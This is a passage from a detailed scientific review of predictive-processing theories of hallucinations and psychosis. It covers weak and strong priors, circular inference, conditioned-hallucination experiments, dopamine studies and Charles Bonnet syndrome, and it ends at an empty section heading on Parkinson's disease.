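Fletcher and Frith place the fault in the prediction errors themselves. They argue that one disturbance could cause both hallucinations and delusions, since these errors drive both perception and learning. Adams, Stephan and colleagues (2013), in *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis*, give the example of a car with an oversensitive temperature warning light. The garage finds no fault, but the light keeps flashing. The driver reasons soundly but gives the light too much weight, so he begins to suspect the garage.

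Fletcher and Frith's evidence comes mainly from learning. Healthy people are slow to learn about a stimulus that has repeatedly predicted nothing, and some studies have found that people with schizophrenia learn about it faster. In a group of 14 people with early psychosis, the midbrain also distinguished less between important and unimportant events than in matched controls, and sometimes responded more to the unimportant ones. This account explains well why ordinary events seem significant to patients, but less well why someone hears a sentence, since a strong prediction error only signals that something needs an explanation.

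Adams and colleagues argue that psychosis generally involves priors that are too weak relative to sensory evidence. They simulated a listener hearing birdsong, using a model whose higher level predicted the song's structure and whose lower level predicted individual chirps. When they left out the last three chirps, the normal model produced a large prediction error and briefly "heard" a chirp at the right moment, though its pitch was too low. When they reduced precision at the higher level, the model failed to perceive one of the real chirps and responded less to the missing ones, but it did not hallucinate.

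The model hallucinated only when Adams and colleagues also reduced sensory precision, by a factor of about 55. It then lost track of the song and went on perceiving chirps after it had ended. The weighted average alone would not have predicted this, because the higher level was far more precise relative to the senses in the normal version, which followed the song well. When a sound changes over time, hearing apparently has to be reliable enough to keep predictions on track. Adams and colleagues compare this simulated state to hallucinations in organic brain disease, and think hallucinations in schizophrenia are more likely to come from a failure to dampen the effects of one's own inner speech.

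In *Hallucinations and Strong Priors* (2018), Corlett, Horga and colleagues argue that overly precise priors can cause hallucinations. Consistent with this, Powers and colleagues found that people who hear voices are especially prone to conditioned hallucinations, in which people report an absent stimulus when a cue previously paired with it appears.

This account has to explain why the prior persists. If a prior of precision 4 updates normally and each auditory input indicates silence with a precision of 1, the estimate falls from 0.8 after one input to 0.5 after four and 0.2 after sixteen. The person must therefore either update the prior slowly or take the hallucinated voice itself as confirmation of it.

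In 2013, Renaud Jardri and Sophie Denève proposed circular inference, in which the brain treats a conclusion as new evidence for that same conclusion. Levels of the brain exchange signals in both directions, so each level has to discount its own signals when they come back. Inhibitory neurons probably do much of this discounting. If inhibition is too weak, a level can receive its own signal back and count it again.

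For example, a woman's expectations might favour a voice by 2 to 1 while the evidence from her ears favours silence by 4 to 1. Combining the two correctly gives a 33% chance of a voice. If her brain counts the expectation three times, the chance rises to 67%. Counting evidence more than once can also turn noise into a voice without any expectation. If random activity favours a voice by 3 to 2 and her brain counts it five times, she will be 88% sure there is a voice. *From hallucinations to synaesthesia* includes a simulated hallucination of this second kind, in which hearing and sight both receive weak, noisy evidence and the model has no prior.

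The formula gives different predictions for these faults, if everything else stays normal.

| Fault | Illusions that depend on expectation | Certainty about the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors too strong | Weaker | High |
| Sensory precision too low | Stronger | Low |
| Prior too precise | Stronger | High |
| Circular inference | Stronger if the brain recounts the prior, weaker if it recounts the evidence | Higher than the evidence warrants |

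Rappe and Wilkinson, in *Counterfactual cognition and psychosis*, object that all such accounts assume a healthy brain does not generate inaccurate hypotheses. They argue that it does so constantly, when people plan, imagine or consider what would happen if they bit into an apple. On their view, psychosis may be a failure to keep these hypotheses separate from those about the actual world. A predictive brain would then also need some form of reality monitoring, which the formula does not include.

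### Evidence for weak and strong priors

The inside of a hollow mask usually looks like a face bulging outwards, because people expect faces to be convex and this expectation overrides the depth information from their eyes. People with schizophrenia are less susceptible to the illusion, which suggests that they give prior expectations less weight. They are also worse than other people at following a moving target with their eyes when it passes behind an obstacle and they have to predict its path, but better when it changes direction unpredictably. These findings are valuable because poor attention or general cognitive impairment should not make patients more accurate.

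Studies of hallucinations suggest the opposite. Besides the findings on conditioned hallucinations, Cassidy, Balsam and colleagues (2018) found that hallucinating patients heard tone lengths as closer to what they expected, even when those expectations were imprecise. The 2026 study *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* also suggests this.

The conflict may arise partly because the studies recruited different people. Hollow mask studies usually compare people with and without schizophrenia, whereas the strong-prior studies single out people who hallucinate. According to *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis*, the psychotic patients without hallucinations in the conditioning experiment may even have had weak priors. Researchers could therefore test whether the patients most prone to conditioned hallucinations also correctly see the mask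 as hollow. If they do, sorting patients into groups cannot resolve the conflict, because it exists within individuals.

Adams and colleagues offer a different solution that separates lasting traits of schizophrenia from the temporary state of acute psychosis. They associate weak priors with the traits and suggest that some symptoms of the acute state come from a compensating increase in prior precision. Resistance to the hollow-mask illusion fits this poorly because it depends on the acute state, when priors should be strong. Adams and colleagues classify it as a state abnormality in one part of their paper and as a trait phenomenon in another.

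### Different priors at different levels

*A continuum hypothesis of psychotomimetic rapid antidepressants* traces how theorists moved from strong priors to weak ones, then to a distinction between state and trait, and finally to the idea that precision changes differently at different levels of the hierarchy. In this latest version, priors in early perceptual processing are too weak, perhaps especially early in the illness, while higher-level beliefs become stronger and can start to dominate perception.

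*The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* proposes that weak low-level priors, which make perception uncertain, could lead the brain to compensate by relying more on general knowledge and belief. The man who believes his neighbour is threatening him might hear a muffled noise through the wall. If his brain does not confidently predict how water pipes sound, the noise remains ambiguous, and his belief could make him hear it as a threat. This compensation could also explain why delusions are often flexible early in psychosis and fixed later.

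This is a reasonable idea, and some findings suggest that levels matter. *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal* reports that psychosis-prone people held more firmly to beliefs they had formed early in a task where all the evidence was clearly visible. It attributes the contrast with visual illusions to the kind of prior involved, since its task depended on flexible beliefs and illusions depend on priors built into the senses.

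### Does the hierarchy proposal predict anything?

If priors at each of two levels can be weak, normal or strong, there are nine possible patterns, or 81 if the pattern can differ between early and late illness. A theory that priors vary by level and stage, without specifying how, is compatible with all 81. An experiment could refute the theory if it predicted weak low-level and strong high-level priors in people who hallucinate, because only one of the nine patterns would fit.

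The evidence does not fit that stricter version well. In *Anomalous Perceptions and Beliefs*, healthy participants used prior knowledge to interpret ambiguous images. Those more prone to hallucinations relied more on prior knowledge of both the gist and the details, whereas those more prone to delusions relied less on knowledge of the details. If details correspond to the lower level, hallucination-proneness is associated with strong priors at both levels. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* nevertheless presents this study as support for different weightings at different levels, which shows how easily the looser version can accommodate a result that does not fit the stricter one.

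Researchers also need to decide which level a prior belongs to before they see the data. The hollow-mask illusion depends on knowing what faces look like, yet theorists usually treat illusions as evidence about low-level priors. In *Overly Strong Priors for Socially Meaningful Visual Signals*, Stuke, Kress and colleagues (2021) linked psychosis-proneness in 39 healthy people to strong priors for faces and direct gaze, which they classed as high-level. Without an independent reason to treat these two kinds of knowledge about faces differently, researchers may be assigning the level according to whether the prior turned out weak or strong.

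A simple calculation shows a further problem with the idea of compensation. Suppose a higher level holds a strong belief that somebody is speaking (precision 100), but the belief can affect the estimate of the sound only through a weak low-level prior (precision 1). Because the uncertainties add, the expectation reaches the sound with a precision of only 0.99. Against a sensory precision of 4, the estimate is 0.2, the same as for the person with reliable hearing in the first table. In this model, a strong belief cannot make up for a weak low-level prior unless the sensory evidence is also weak or the belief reaches perception by another route. The proposal would be more informative if it specified which of these it assumes.

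One way to test a strict version of this account is to compare perceptual and cognitive expectations at different stages of psychosis. *Influence of Prior Beliefs on Perception in Early Psychosis* (Haarsma, Knolle and colleagues, 2020) did this with two listening tasks, comparing people with early warning signs of psychosis with people who were already ill. Following the same people over time would show whether low-level priors weaken before high-level beliefs strengthen. If the strict version is right, the people in a group with the weakest low-level priors should also have the strongest high-level ones.

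Brain measurements could help too, because most studies infer precision from the behaviour that precision is supposed to explain. According to *The promise of layer-specific neuroimaging for testing predictive coding theories of psychosis*, these models are poorly constrained because there are few direct measures. In the standard theory, the upper layers of the cortex send prediction errors upwards and the deeper layers send predictions downwards. Scans that separate the layers might therefore show whether people who hallucinate have unusually strong predictions, without relying on their reports.

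*The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* itself warns that a theory flexible enough to explain everything would be of little use, and calls for experiments that could falsify specific claims. It also describes predictive coding as a general framework that researchers should judge by whether it helps them understand psychosis. That standard is fair, but a framework that would fit any result gains no support from the results it fits. *Computational psychiatry* says it is now hard to find a psychiatric condition that nobody has explained by abnormal precision. For instance, Rappe and Wilkinson note that researchers also attribute autism to too much precision on sensory evidence, even though autism and psychosis look very different.

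### Dopamine and NMDA receptors

In the standard version of the theory, higher levels send predictions mainly through NMDA receptors, which respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate, while dopamine helps set precision. Underactive NMDA receptors would then make priors less precise, and excess dopamine would make sensory evidence more precise. Evidence from ketamine, which blocks NMDA receptors, partly supports this account. Adams and colleagues report that ketamine reproduces many of the lasting abnormalities of schizophrenia, along with a feeling that the world has become strange. But it does not reliably make people hear voices, and it does not make them resist the hollow-mask illusion, as weakened priors should.

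Dopamine matters clinically because established antipsychotic drugs block its D2 receptors, but its role in the formula is uncertain. Cassidy and colleagues found that the bias towards expectation was associated with excess dopamine, whereas the standard version predicts a bias towards the senses. Benrimoh and colleagues link dopamine to confidence about one's own course of action, such as listening for a reply, which could strengthen the expectation of a voice. Adams and colleagues add that two types of dopamine receptor, D1 and D2, have opposite effects on how strongly neurons respond, so excess dopamine need not move precision in one direction. They also note that patients whose symptoms persist on dopamine-blocking drugs do not make unusually large amounts of dopamine in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Psychotic symptoms can therefore apparently continue without excess dopamine.

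## Experiments on expectation and hallucination

Researchers can test the strong-prior account by teaching people to expect a stimulus and then leaving it out. In the 1940s, the psychologist D. G. Ellson repeatedly paired a visual cue with a faint sound, and some people later reported the sound when only the cue appeared. In a 2002 study they called preliminary, Kot and Serper reported that hallucinating patients with schizophrenia were more susceptible to this kind of conditioning. Newer versions of the experiment also estimate how much weight each person gives to the expectation.

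### Voice-hearers with and without a psychotic illness

Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, asked participants to listen for a tone in white noise while they looked at a checkerboard. The researchers first measured how loud the tone had to be for each person to report it 75% of the time. Early in the experiment, the checkerboard usually came with a tone at this threshold volume, so participants learned to expect one. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, the tones became quieter and were more often absent. The researchers counted each report of a tone on a trial without one as a conditioned hallucination.

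To separate the effects of hearing voices from those of psychotic illness, Powers and colleagues recruited four groups: 15 people with a psychotic illness who heard voices, 14 with a similar illness who did not, 15 who heard voices every day but had no diagnosis, and 15 with neither voices nor a diagnosis. The undiagnosed voice-hearers explained their voices in metaphysical terms.

All four groups sometimes reported hearing tones that were not played. The two groups that heard voices did so more often than the two that did not, whether or not they were ill. The published statistics imply a difference of a little over one standard deviation, far larger than the 0.41 between patients who hallucinate and those who do not in memory tests of externalising. Voice-hearers were also more confident in these reports. The groups differed only when the tone was absent or so quiet that people were expected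 to report it only a quarter of the time.

Participants might have pressed "yes" because they expected a tone, without hearing anything. To check this, Powers and colleagues used functional MRI to find the brain areas that responded to real tones. On trials without a tone, these areas were more active when participants reported hearing one than when they correctly reported none. This makes it more likely that participants heard something, but not that expectation caused it, since a random burst of activity in the auditory cortex could also lead someone to report a tone. Brain responses during conditioned hallucinations did not differ between the groups. The anterior insula was active during these hallucinations, and its activity also tracked the vividness of imagery and perception in Dijkstra and Fleming's experiments.

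### What the fitted model adds

Powers and colleagues then fitted a hierarchical Gaussian filter to each person's answers. The model tracks three beliefs: whether there was a tone on this trial, how strongly the checkerboard predicts a tone, and how quickly that link is changing. The parameter ν (nu) sets the weight of the expectation relative to the evidence, much like the ratio of the two precisions in the weighted average. When ν is 1 they count equally, and when it is above 1 the expectation counts for more.

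Suppose two people have learned to expect a tone with a probability of 0.75. The table shows how strongly each would believe that a tone was present if the model simply averaged this expectation with the evidence. The values of ν are invented.

| Tone on this trial | Evidence | Belief if ν = 0.5 | Belief if ν = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At threshold | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Very quiet | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
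| Absent | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When the tone is at threshold, expectation and evidence agree, so ν makes no difference. The two people diverge as the tone gets fainter, which is roughly the pattern Powers and colleagues observed.

In the fitted models, ν, the weight given to priors, was higher in people who heard voices, regardless of diagnosis. People with a psychotic illness, whether or not they heard voices, were slower to recognize that the link between checkerboard and tone had become unstable. These results link heavily weighted priors to hallucinations, and rigid beliefs about how the world changes to psychosis in general. If this distinction holds up, it would be evidence against theories that attribute both to a single fault.

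But Powers and colleagues estimated ν from the same button presses they used to count conditioned hallucinations, so someone who reports many absent tones will almost inevitably receive a high ν. In a later study with the same model, ν and conditioned hallucinations correlated at 0.70. To say that voice-hearers have a higher ν is therefore partly to say that they report more absent tones.

Powers and colleagues also argue that the groups differed in perception, not in how they made decisions, because the part of the model that turns beliefs into answers did not differ between groups. But later papers describe that part as having only one adjustable parameter, which sets how noisy the answers are. The model can therefore represent a simple preference for "yes" only as a stronger belief that there was a tone.

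### Whether the effect follows the symptoms

If heavy priors cause hallucinations, the weight of a person's priors should rise and fall with their hallucinations. Kafadar, Fisher and colleagues (2022), in *Conditioned Hallucinations and Prior Overweighting Are State-Sensitive Markers of Hallucination Susceptibility*, gave the task to 249 people who hallucinated and 209 who did not. The rate of conditioned hallucinations was related to how often people had hallucinated at their worst, but more closely to how much they had hallucinated recently. When 40 of the hallucinating participants repeated the task later, changes in their conditioned hallucinations and in ν, the estimated weight of their priors, correlated with changes in how often they heard voices.

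Retesting the same people is an improvement because it rules out stable differences between people, such as education or verbal ability, as explanations. It also fits the proposal by Adams and colleagues that strong priors belong to the acute state of schizophrenia rather than its lasting traits. But it doesn't establish whether strong priors cause hallucinations or hallucinations cause strong priors. When a person's voices get worse, they may distract her from detecting a tone in noise, or hearing them so often may lead her to expect sounds.

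### Spoken words and larger online samples

Benrimoh, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for Reduced Sensory Precision and Increased Reliance on Priors*, replaced the tone with a spoken nonsense word, such as "dob" or "bez", and paired it with a visual pattern. They tested 88 people online, none of whom reported a psychotic illness. The 15 most hallucination-prone participants reported hearing absent words more often than the other 73. The half of the sample who had recently had hallucination-like experiences also reported absent words more often than the other half, and had a higher ν. However, ν was not reliably related to general hallucination-proneness.

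Hallucination-prone participants also heard less well than the others. They needed louder words to reach the 75% threshold, and in the main experiment they still missed more of the loudest words. They were less confident too, whereas the voice-hearers in the 2017 study had been more confident. Poor hearing alone could raise ν, because ν is the weight of the prior relative to the sensory evidence. Benrimoh and colleagues think that low sensory precision and a strong prior both contributed. They cite the poor detection as a sign of low sensory precision, and they cite the prone participants' more frequent reports of absent words, at both the beginning and the end of the experiment, as a sign of a strong prior.

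Inattention could produce much of the same pattern. Participants who click carelessly would need louder words during calibration, miss clear words, report absent ones and answer more randomly. The most hallucination-prone participants did give noisier answers. Participants who also filled in the questionnaires carelessly would tick odd experiences that most people deny, which would put them in the hallucination-prone group. Benrimoh and colleagues removed eight people whose data failed quality checks and acknowledge that online self-reports may be inaccurate. They did not correct for the number of tests they ran.

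Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, ran a stricter test, registering their hypotheses and exclusion rules in advance. After 102 exclusions, 447 online participants listened for a tone while looking at pictures of spiders or flowers. More hallucination-prone people again reported more absent tones and had a higher ν, but the effects were small. Each standard deviation increase in hallucination-proneness was associated with about 16% higher odds of reporting an absent tone, and hallucination-proneness explained only 1 to 2% of the variation in ν. Hearing thresholds were unrelated to hallucination-proneness (r = 0.06), which casts doubt on the smaller study's finding that more hallucination-prone people had poorer hearing, although that study used a word rather than a tone.

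Trait anxiety had the opposite effect in this sample. Anxious people reported hearing fewer absent tones and had a lower ν, even though they also tended to be more hallucination-prone. A study that measured only one of these traits could therefore underestimate its effect.

### Threat and stress

Because many voices in psychosis are hostile, theorists have suggested that people learn threatening expectations quickly and give them up slowly. Martin and colleagues tested this idea with the spider pictures, which overall produced no more conditioned hallucinations than the flowers did. Participants who were afraid of spiders reported hearing more absent tones in the early and middle blocks and fewer towards the end, as if they had both learned and dropped the link faster. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, and the interaction behind it barely reached significance (p = 0.0498).

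Friesen, Labilloy and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Affect and Priors in the Generation of Hallucinations*, tested the effect of stress in a pilot study. They compared 12 patients, five with a first episode of psychosis and seven at high risk of one, with 15 controls. Participants listened for emotional words such as "joy" or "hate". After the first of three blocks, they spent about three minutes on a stressful or a non-stressful activity. The stressful activity was either mental arithmetic beyond their ability, with recorded criticism of their performance, or unpleasant pictures and music. Across all participants, ν was higher in the stressful runs (difference = 0.054, p = 0.033).

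Patients reported hearing a word on 18.7% of the trials without one, and controls on 12.0%. This difference was not significant across both sessions (p = 0.167), but Friesen and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the first session alone. The first-session figures are doubtful because the paper gives a standard error of 0.004 for ν, when groups this small and variable should produce one of roughly 0.03 to 0.06. The average values of ν are also odd. They were 0.66 for patients and 0.56 for controls, so if ν means what it did in 2017, both groups relied more on what they heard than on what they expected.

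### Two-tone images and disguised speech

In some tasks, saying "yes" more often does not improve a person's score. Teufel and colleagues (2015) used two-tone images, pictures reduced to patches of black and white, most of which are hard to make out until one has seen the original. *Susceptibility to auditory hallucinations is associated with spontaneous but not directed modulation* (Alderson-Day, Moffatt and colleagues, 2022) reports that people at risk of psychosis and healthy controls tried to discriminate these images before and after seeing the original pictures of people and animals. Both groups improved, and the at-risk group improved more. Among 40 healthy people, improvement correlated with hallucination-proneness (r = 0.42) and delusion-proneness (r = 0.33).

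This is some of the better evidence for strong priors, because neither a preference for one answer nor a general impairment would make people better at the task. However, the correlations are imprecise. With 40 people, the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about 0.13 to 0.65.

Alderson-Day and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect with sound. They used sine-wave speech, in which a few whistling tones follow the main frequencies of a sentence. Most people do not recognise it as speech until they have heard some of the original sentences. In the first experiment, 60 students judged whether clips contained speech, and their sensitivity rose from 1.47 to 2.17 after they heard the originals. But the improvement had no relationship with hallucination-proneness (r = 0.02, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.28). There was also no relationship in a second experiment with 60 people and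 a different questionnaire, or in a third with 99 people and another kind of disguised speech. The first experiment's interval excludes the 0.42 that Teufel and colleagues found, so its sample was large enough to detect an effect of that size.

In a fourth experiment, 134 people listened to sounds without knowing that they contained disguised speech. The more hallucination-prone people were, the more likely they were to notice the speech. They also remembered more of the hidden words afterwards, so they must have decoded some of it. Alderson-Day and colleagues conclude that hallucination-prone people apply their own knowledge of speech without prompting, rather than making unusually heavy use of expectations given to them.

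In *Modeling perception and behavior in individuals at clinical high risk for psychosis*, Kafadar, Mittal and colleagues (2020) found a similar result in a small study. Their estimates of ν from the conditioning task correlated at 0.75 with how often 23 participants detected disguised speech before any training. This is a fairer test of ν than its correlation with conditioned hallucinations, because ν was estimated from different responses than those it was used to predict. However, the result did not hold in a rank-based test, so a few extreme participants may have produced it.

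### Dopamine, tone lengths and confident mice

Cassidy and colleagues played people several tones and asked them to reproduce the length of the last one instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. If the earlier tones lasted about 0.7 seconds and the last one 0.9, somebody who relies on expectation might reproduce 0.8. People should rely on the earlier tones more when those were all alike than when they varied, but patients with more severe hallucinations adjusted less to this difference. A tendency to answer "yes" could not produce this graded error towards the average, though a poor sense of time would. The researchers also found that reliance on the earlier tones correlated with dopamine, but either could cause the other.

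Schmack and colleagues (2021) worked with mice, so they could change dopamine directly. In *Striatal dopamine mediates hallucination-like perception in mice*, they trained each mouse to choose one opening if it heard a tone in noise and another if it did not. Correct choices earned a reward after an unpredictable delay, and the time a mouse was willing to wait measured its confidence. A wrong report of a tone followed by a long wait counted as a hallucination-like percept. In a similar task, people who reported more hallucination-like experiences in daily life made more of these confident false alarms.

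The mice made confident false alarms more often when given ketamine, and also when tones were more frequent, which presumably raised their expectation of hearing one. Dopamine in the striatum was higher just before these errors. Boosting dopamine release there made the errors more common, and the antipsychotic haloperidol reversed this effect. This is much stronger causal evidence than any of the human studies provide. It is less certain what the mice experienced. A long wait probably rules out careless guessing, but a mouse with a strong expectation might wait just as long without having heard anything.

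### One's own guesses and other people's cues

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the expectation. In *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (2026), Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues asked whether it matters if people form the expectation themselves.

Their first experiment tested how well 92 healthy people could tell distorted speech from similar sounds with no intelligible words. They made the speech by splitting a recorded word into 16 frequency bands and replacing each band with noise that rose and fell in the same way. For the unintelligible version, they swapped the patterns of the high and low bands. Participants heard each of 100 sounds in five steps of increasing clarity. After every step, they said whether there was a word and, if so, typed it and rated their confidence.

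Batkovskyte and colleagues split the sample at the median hallucination-proneness score. At full clarity, the more prone half had a sensitivity of 1.57, compared with 1.88 for the other half, and the difference was smaller one clarity step below. Both halves leaned towards "no" when the sounds were unclear, but the more prone half did so less, and at full clarity it leaned towards "yes". Converted into approximate percentages, the two halves recognised real speech about equally often at full clarity (84% and 82%), but the more prone half reported a word in about 29% of the unintelligible sounds, compared with 17% for the other half.

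The analysis is fragile. Batkovskyte and colleagues split participants at the median score of 21 to gain statistical power, but splitting a continuous score usually reduces it. Someone who scored 22 was grouped with someone who scored over 100, while someone who scored 20 went into the other group. The main group differences also only just reached significance (p = 0.039 for sensitivity and about 0.049 for criterion). However, delusion-proneness predicted neither measure, which suggests the effect was not due to general oddness or careless answering.

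The second experiment used the scores without splitting them into groups. It analysed 98 of 100 participants, who heard 80 distorted words, each in the same five steps of clarity. Before the first step, they heard a preview at the same low clarity as that step. On half the trials, they then read a word on the screen and were told it was the guess of a speech-recognition program that was not always right. On the other half, they typed their own guess. Both kinds of cue were right half the time. When a participant's guess was meant to be right, the computer played the word they had typed, using distorted versions of about 8,000 words that the researchers had prepared.

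Everyone relied more on their own guesses than on the program's. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each standard deviation increase in hallucination-proneness score, calculated from the published slopes.

| Cue | Cue was right | Cue was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own guess | 0.2 higher (not significant) | 2.0 lower |
| Word on the screen | 1.8 lower | 0.9 lower (not significant) |

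People more prone to hallucination therefore did worse when their own guess was wrong and when a correct cue came from outside. A second measure compared each answer with both the wrong cue and the word actually played. The more hallucination-prone people were, the closer their answers stayed to their own wrong guesses, but not to the program's, and these two effects differed significantly (p = 0.006). Batkovskyte and colleagues suggest that hallucination-prone people overestimate the precision of their own minds' predictions and underestimate the precision of predictions from outside. If so, other people's corrections would do little to weaken a hallucination.

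The idea could also reconcile some of the earlier results. Hallucination-prone people would gain nothing extra from sentences that an experimenter plays to them, but would readily apply their own knowledge of speech, as Alderson-Day and colleagues found. The at-risk patients who gained more from seeing the original pictures fit less well, because an experimenter supplied those pictures. Batkovskyte and colleagues reply that the pictures were obviously reliable, whereas participants in their task could not tell whether a cue was right.

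This result warrants caution. An effect of two percentage points per standard deviation is very small. The statistical model allowed participants to differ in their average score but not in how strongly the type of cue affected them, which tends to make p-values for such comparisons too small. Delusion-proneness was associated with a similar pattern in this experiment, so the effect may not be specific to hallucinations.

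The two kinds of cue also differed in more than their source. Participants typed their own guesses but only read the program's, and typing a word may fix it in memory. They had reason to distrust the program, because the researchers had told them it made mistakes. Participants who stubbornly kept their first answer, or who doubted computers, could have produced these results without hearing anything differently. Researchers could separate these explanations by occasionally showing participants their own earlier guesses under the program's name.

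### Results that do not fit

Not every conditioning study links hallucination-proneness to more false reports. In *Investigating the lateralisation of experimentally induced auditory verbal hallucinations*, people who were more prone to hallucinations reported hearing fewer absent words, although the statistical evidence was weak. The paper suggests that the conditioning may have given everyone such a strong expectation that individual differences disappeared. That is possible, but a theory that predicts more false reports in prone people should also specify in advance how much conditioning would remove the difference.

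Other studies complicate the claim that priors are too strong. *Bayesian accounts of perceptual decisions in the nonclinical continuum of psychosis* describes a task that, unlike the conditioning task, varies the reliability of the prior and the evidence separately. It reports that both were less precise in people with more psychosis-like traits. In *Empirically Integrating the Evidence for Different Predictive Coding Components*, people who often experienced conditioned hallucinations relied more on their internal model, but they were also more sensitive to some prediction errors. Overly precise priors alone should have reduced that sensitivity. *The mechanisms underlying conditioning of phantom percepts differ between those with hallucinations and synesthesia* suggests that the conditioning task works differently in people with synaesthesia, who may, for instance, see colours when they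 read numbers, so two people can report the same absent tone for different reasons.

Most of the positive conditioning studies are also not independent of one another. Albert Powers co-wrote the 2017 study and all its successors described above by Kafadar, Benrimoh, Friesen and Martin and their colleagues. The studies share a task and a model, and a weakness in either would affect all of them. The effects also shrink as the samples grow, from more than one standard deviation among 59 people to the small effects among 447. Some of this decline is expected, since the first study compared people who heard voices every day with people who heard none, while the later one used a questionnaire in the general population. But selective publication may also contribute, as it seems to in the memory tests, so the true difference between voice-hearers and others is probably smaller than the first estimate.

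### Hearing a tone or answering "yes"

Response bias is the most obvious alternative explanation for conditioned hallucinations, and the calibration step makes it harder to detect. Suppose two people hear equally well, but one reports a tone on 10% of trials with no tone and the other, who says "yes" more readily, on 20%. The calibration finds the volume at which each person reports the tone 75% of the time, so the second person receives a quieter tone. That tone is 1.5 standard deviations above the noise, compared with 2.0 for the first person's. In the main experiment, both people report threshold tones equally often, but the second reports more absent tones. A signal detection analysis therefore gives the second person a more liberal criterion and a lower sensitivity, even though the two hear equally well.

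Powers and colleagues (2017) found this whole pattern in their voice-hearers, but a readiness to say "yes" could have produced it without any difference in perception. Two findings count against that explanation. The difference Powers and colleagues found remained after they adjusted for detection thresholds. Benrimoh and colleagues also found that hallucination-prone participants had higher thresholds, whereas people who say "yes" too readily should have lower ones.

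Even if participants do hear a tone, a strong prior is not the only possible cause. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* describes an experiment in which Peter Holland taught animals that a tone signalled sugar water. He then paired the tone, without any sugar water, with a drug that made them ill. Afterwards the animals drank less sugar water, although it had never made them ill. The tone had apparently evoked a representation of the sugar water, which then became linked with the illness. If a checkerboard can evoke the sound of a tone in the same way, a conditioned hallucination might be a mental image that the person mistakes for a real sound, which would be an error of reality monitoring. Powers and colleagues note that a liberal criterion may reflect poor reality monitoring, although their voice-hearers were as good as the others at telling their right answers from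 their wrong ones.

### From a faint tone to a voice

In a conditioned hallucination, a participant hears a brief, expected sound in loud noise after being asked to listen for it. In Friesen's study, people without any psychotic illness reported hearing an absent word on about one trial in eight, so the experience is not unusual. Zeman's objection to the imagery experiments applies here too, because this experience is very different from hearing a fully formed voice. Nonsense words and emotional words make the difference a little smaller, but participants still expect one particular word that the researchers chose.

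More complex hallucinations may be difficult to condition. Martin and colleagues first tried to make participants see absent spiders by pairing a tone with a picture of a spider. They abandoned this design because they could not produce conditioning even in the control group. Batkovskyte's second experiment comes closer to ordinary voice-hearing in one respect, because listeners supply the expected word themselves. But as the speech became clearer, even the more hallucination-prone participants moved away from their wrong guesses, whereas a patient may go on hearing the same voice for years.

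A closer test would use expectations that patients already have. If a patient often hears a voice call him a particular name while a tap is running, researchers could ask him to listen for that name in the sound of water, and for an equally familiar name that the voice never uses. If the strong-prior account is right, he should report the first name more often than the second when neither is there, and more often in the sound of water than in another noise of the same loudness.

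## Hallucinations in eye disease, Parkinson's disease, drug states and sleep

The sensory content of a hallucination, its sense of reality and the person's belief in it usually occur together in psychosis, but can occur separately in other conditions. Someone with failing eyesight may see a detailed figure without believing in it, and someone with derealisation may look at a real street that does not feel real. A general explanation of hallucinations should fit these cases too.

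| Condition | Typical experience | Insight at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Bonnet syndrome | Silent, detailed visions after loss of sight | Usually |
| Parkinson's and Lewy body disease | People, animals, a sense of somebody nearby | Usually at first, often lost later |
| Psychedelic drugs | Moving patterns, distorted surroundings | Usually |
| Anticholinergic drugs | Lifelike people and objects | Often lost |
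| Dreams | Whole scenes and events | Rarely |
| Sleep paralysis | An intruder in the real bedroom | Varies |
| Derealisation | Real surroundings that seem unreal | Most people know the world is real |

### Charles Bonnet syndrome

People with Charles Bonnet syndrome see things that are not there after losing some of their sight, most often through age-related eye disease. Vin, Galbraith and colleagues (2026), in *Compensatory hallucinogenesis across three neuropsychiatric disorders*, give its prevalence among people with vision loss as 10 to 38%. The visions often begin as simple patterns and may develop into faces, buildings or figures marching in procession, sometimes in miniature. They appear suddenly and last for seconds or minutes. Patients see them as part of their surroundings, in sharp focus while the real objects nearby are blurred. Most tolerate them, but 32% report distress.

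In people with eye disease who hallucinate, the visual cortex is unusually active at rest and responds relatively weakly to real stimuli. In a placebo-controlled trial of 16 patients, a weak electrical current intended to inhibit the visual cortex made hallucinations less frequent, and patients whose visual cortex was most excitable beforehand benefited most. Hallucinations also usually stop when treatment, such as a cataract operation, restores sight. The trial was small, but these findings make it likely that lost input and an overactive visual cortex help cause the hallucinations.

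PRM theory can explain the visions without damage to the monitor. If the monitor is still set for the background activity of a healthy visual cortex, it will mistake the raised activity for a signal from the world. Michel attributes blindsight to damage that lowers activity below the level the monitor is set for. Both explanations could be right, but damage to the visual cortex can lead to visions or blindsight, so researchers would need to measure activity in each patient to predict which will occur.

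Predictive processing attributes the visions in eye disease to priors that outweigh poor sensory evidence. But the weighted average of an ordinary prior and poor evidence is an uncertain estimate, whereas these visions are sharper than the patient's real sight. It is also odd to suppose that a patient expects a miniature procession in the living room. Vin and colleagues partly answer this objection by suggesting that overactive early visual areas could produce simple patterns by themselves, while higher areas shape the activity into figures.

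The visions tend to lessen when patients close their eyes, perhaps because the brain becomes more certain that there is nothing to see. The formula can reproduce this. If sensory precision rises from 0.25 to 4 while the signal stays at 0, the estimate under an ordinary prior for a figure falls from 0.8 to 0.2. But a monitor could produce the same effect by discounting visual signals whenever the eyes are shut.

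Most people with poor sight never hallucinate, so lost visual input cannot be the whole cause. Vin and colleagues suggest that some people may hallucinate because their brains don't release extra acetylcholine to compensate. Acetylcholine is a neurotransmitter that appears to increase the weight of sensory evidence. The only direct test they found involved two patients, who hallucinated less after taking a food supplement together with rivastigmine, a drug that raises acetylcholine levels.

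### Prior knowledge in Parkinson's disease and Lewy body disease

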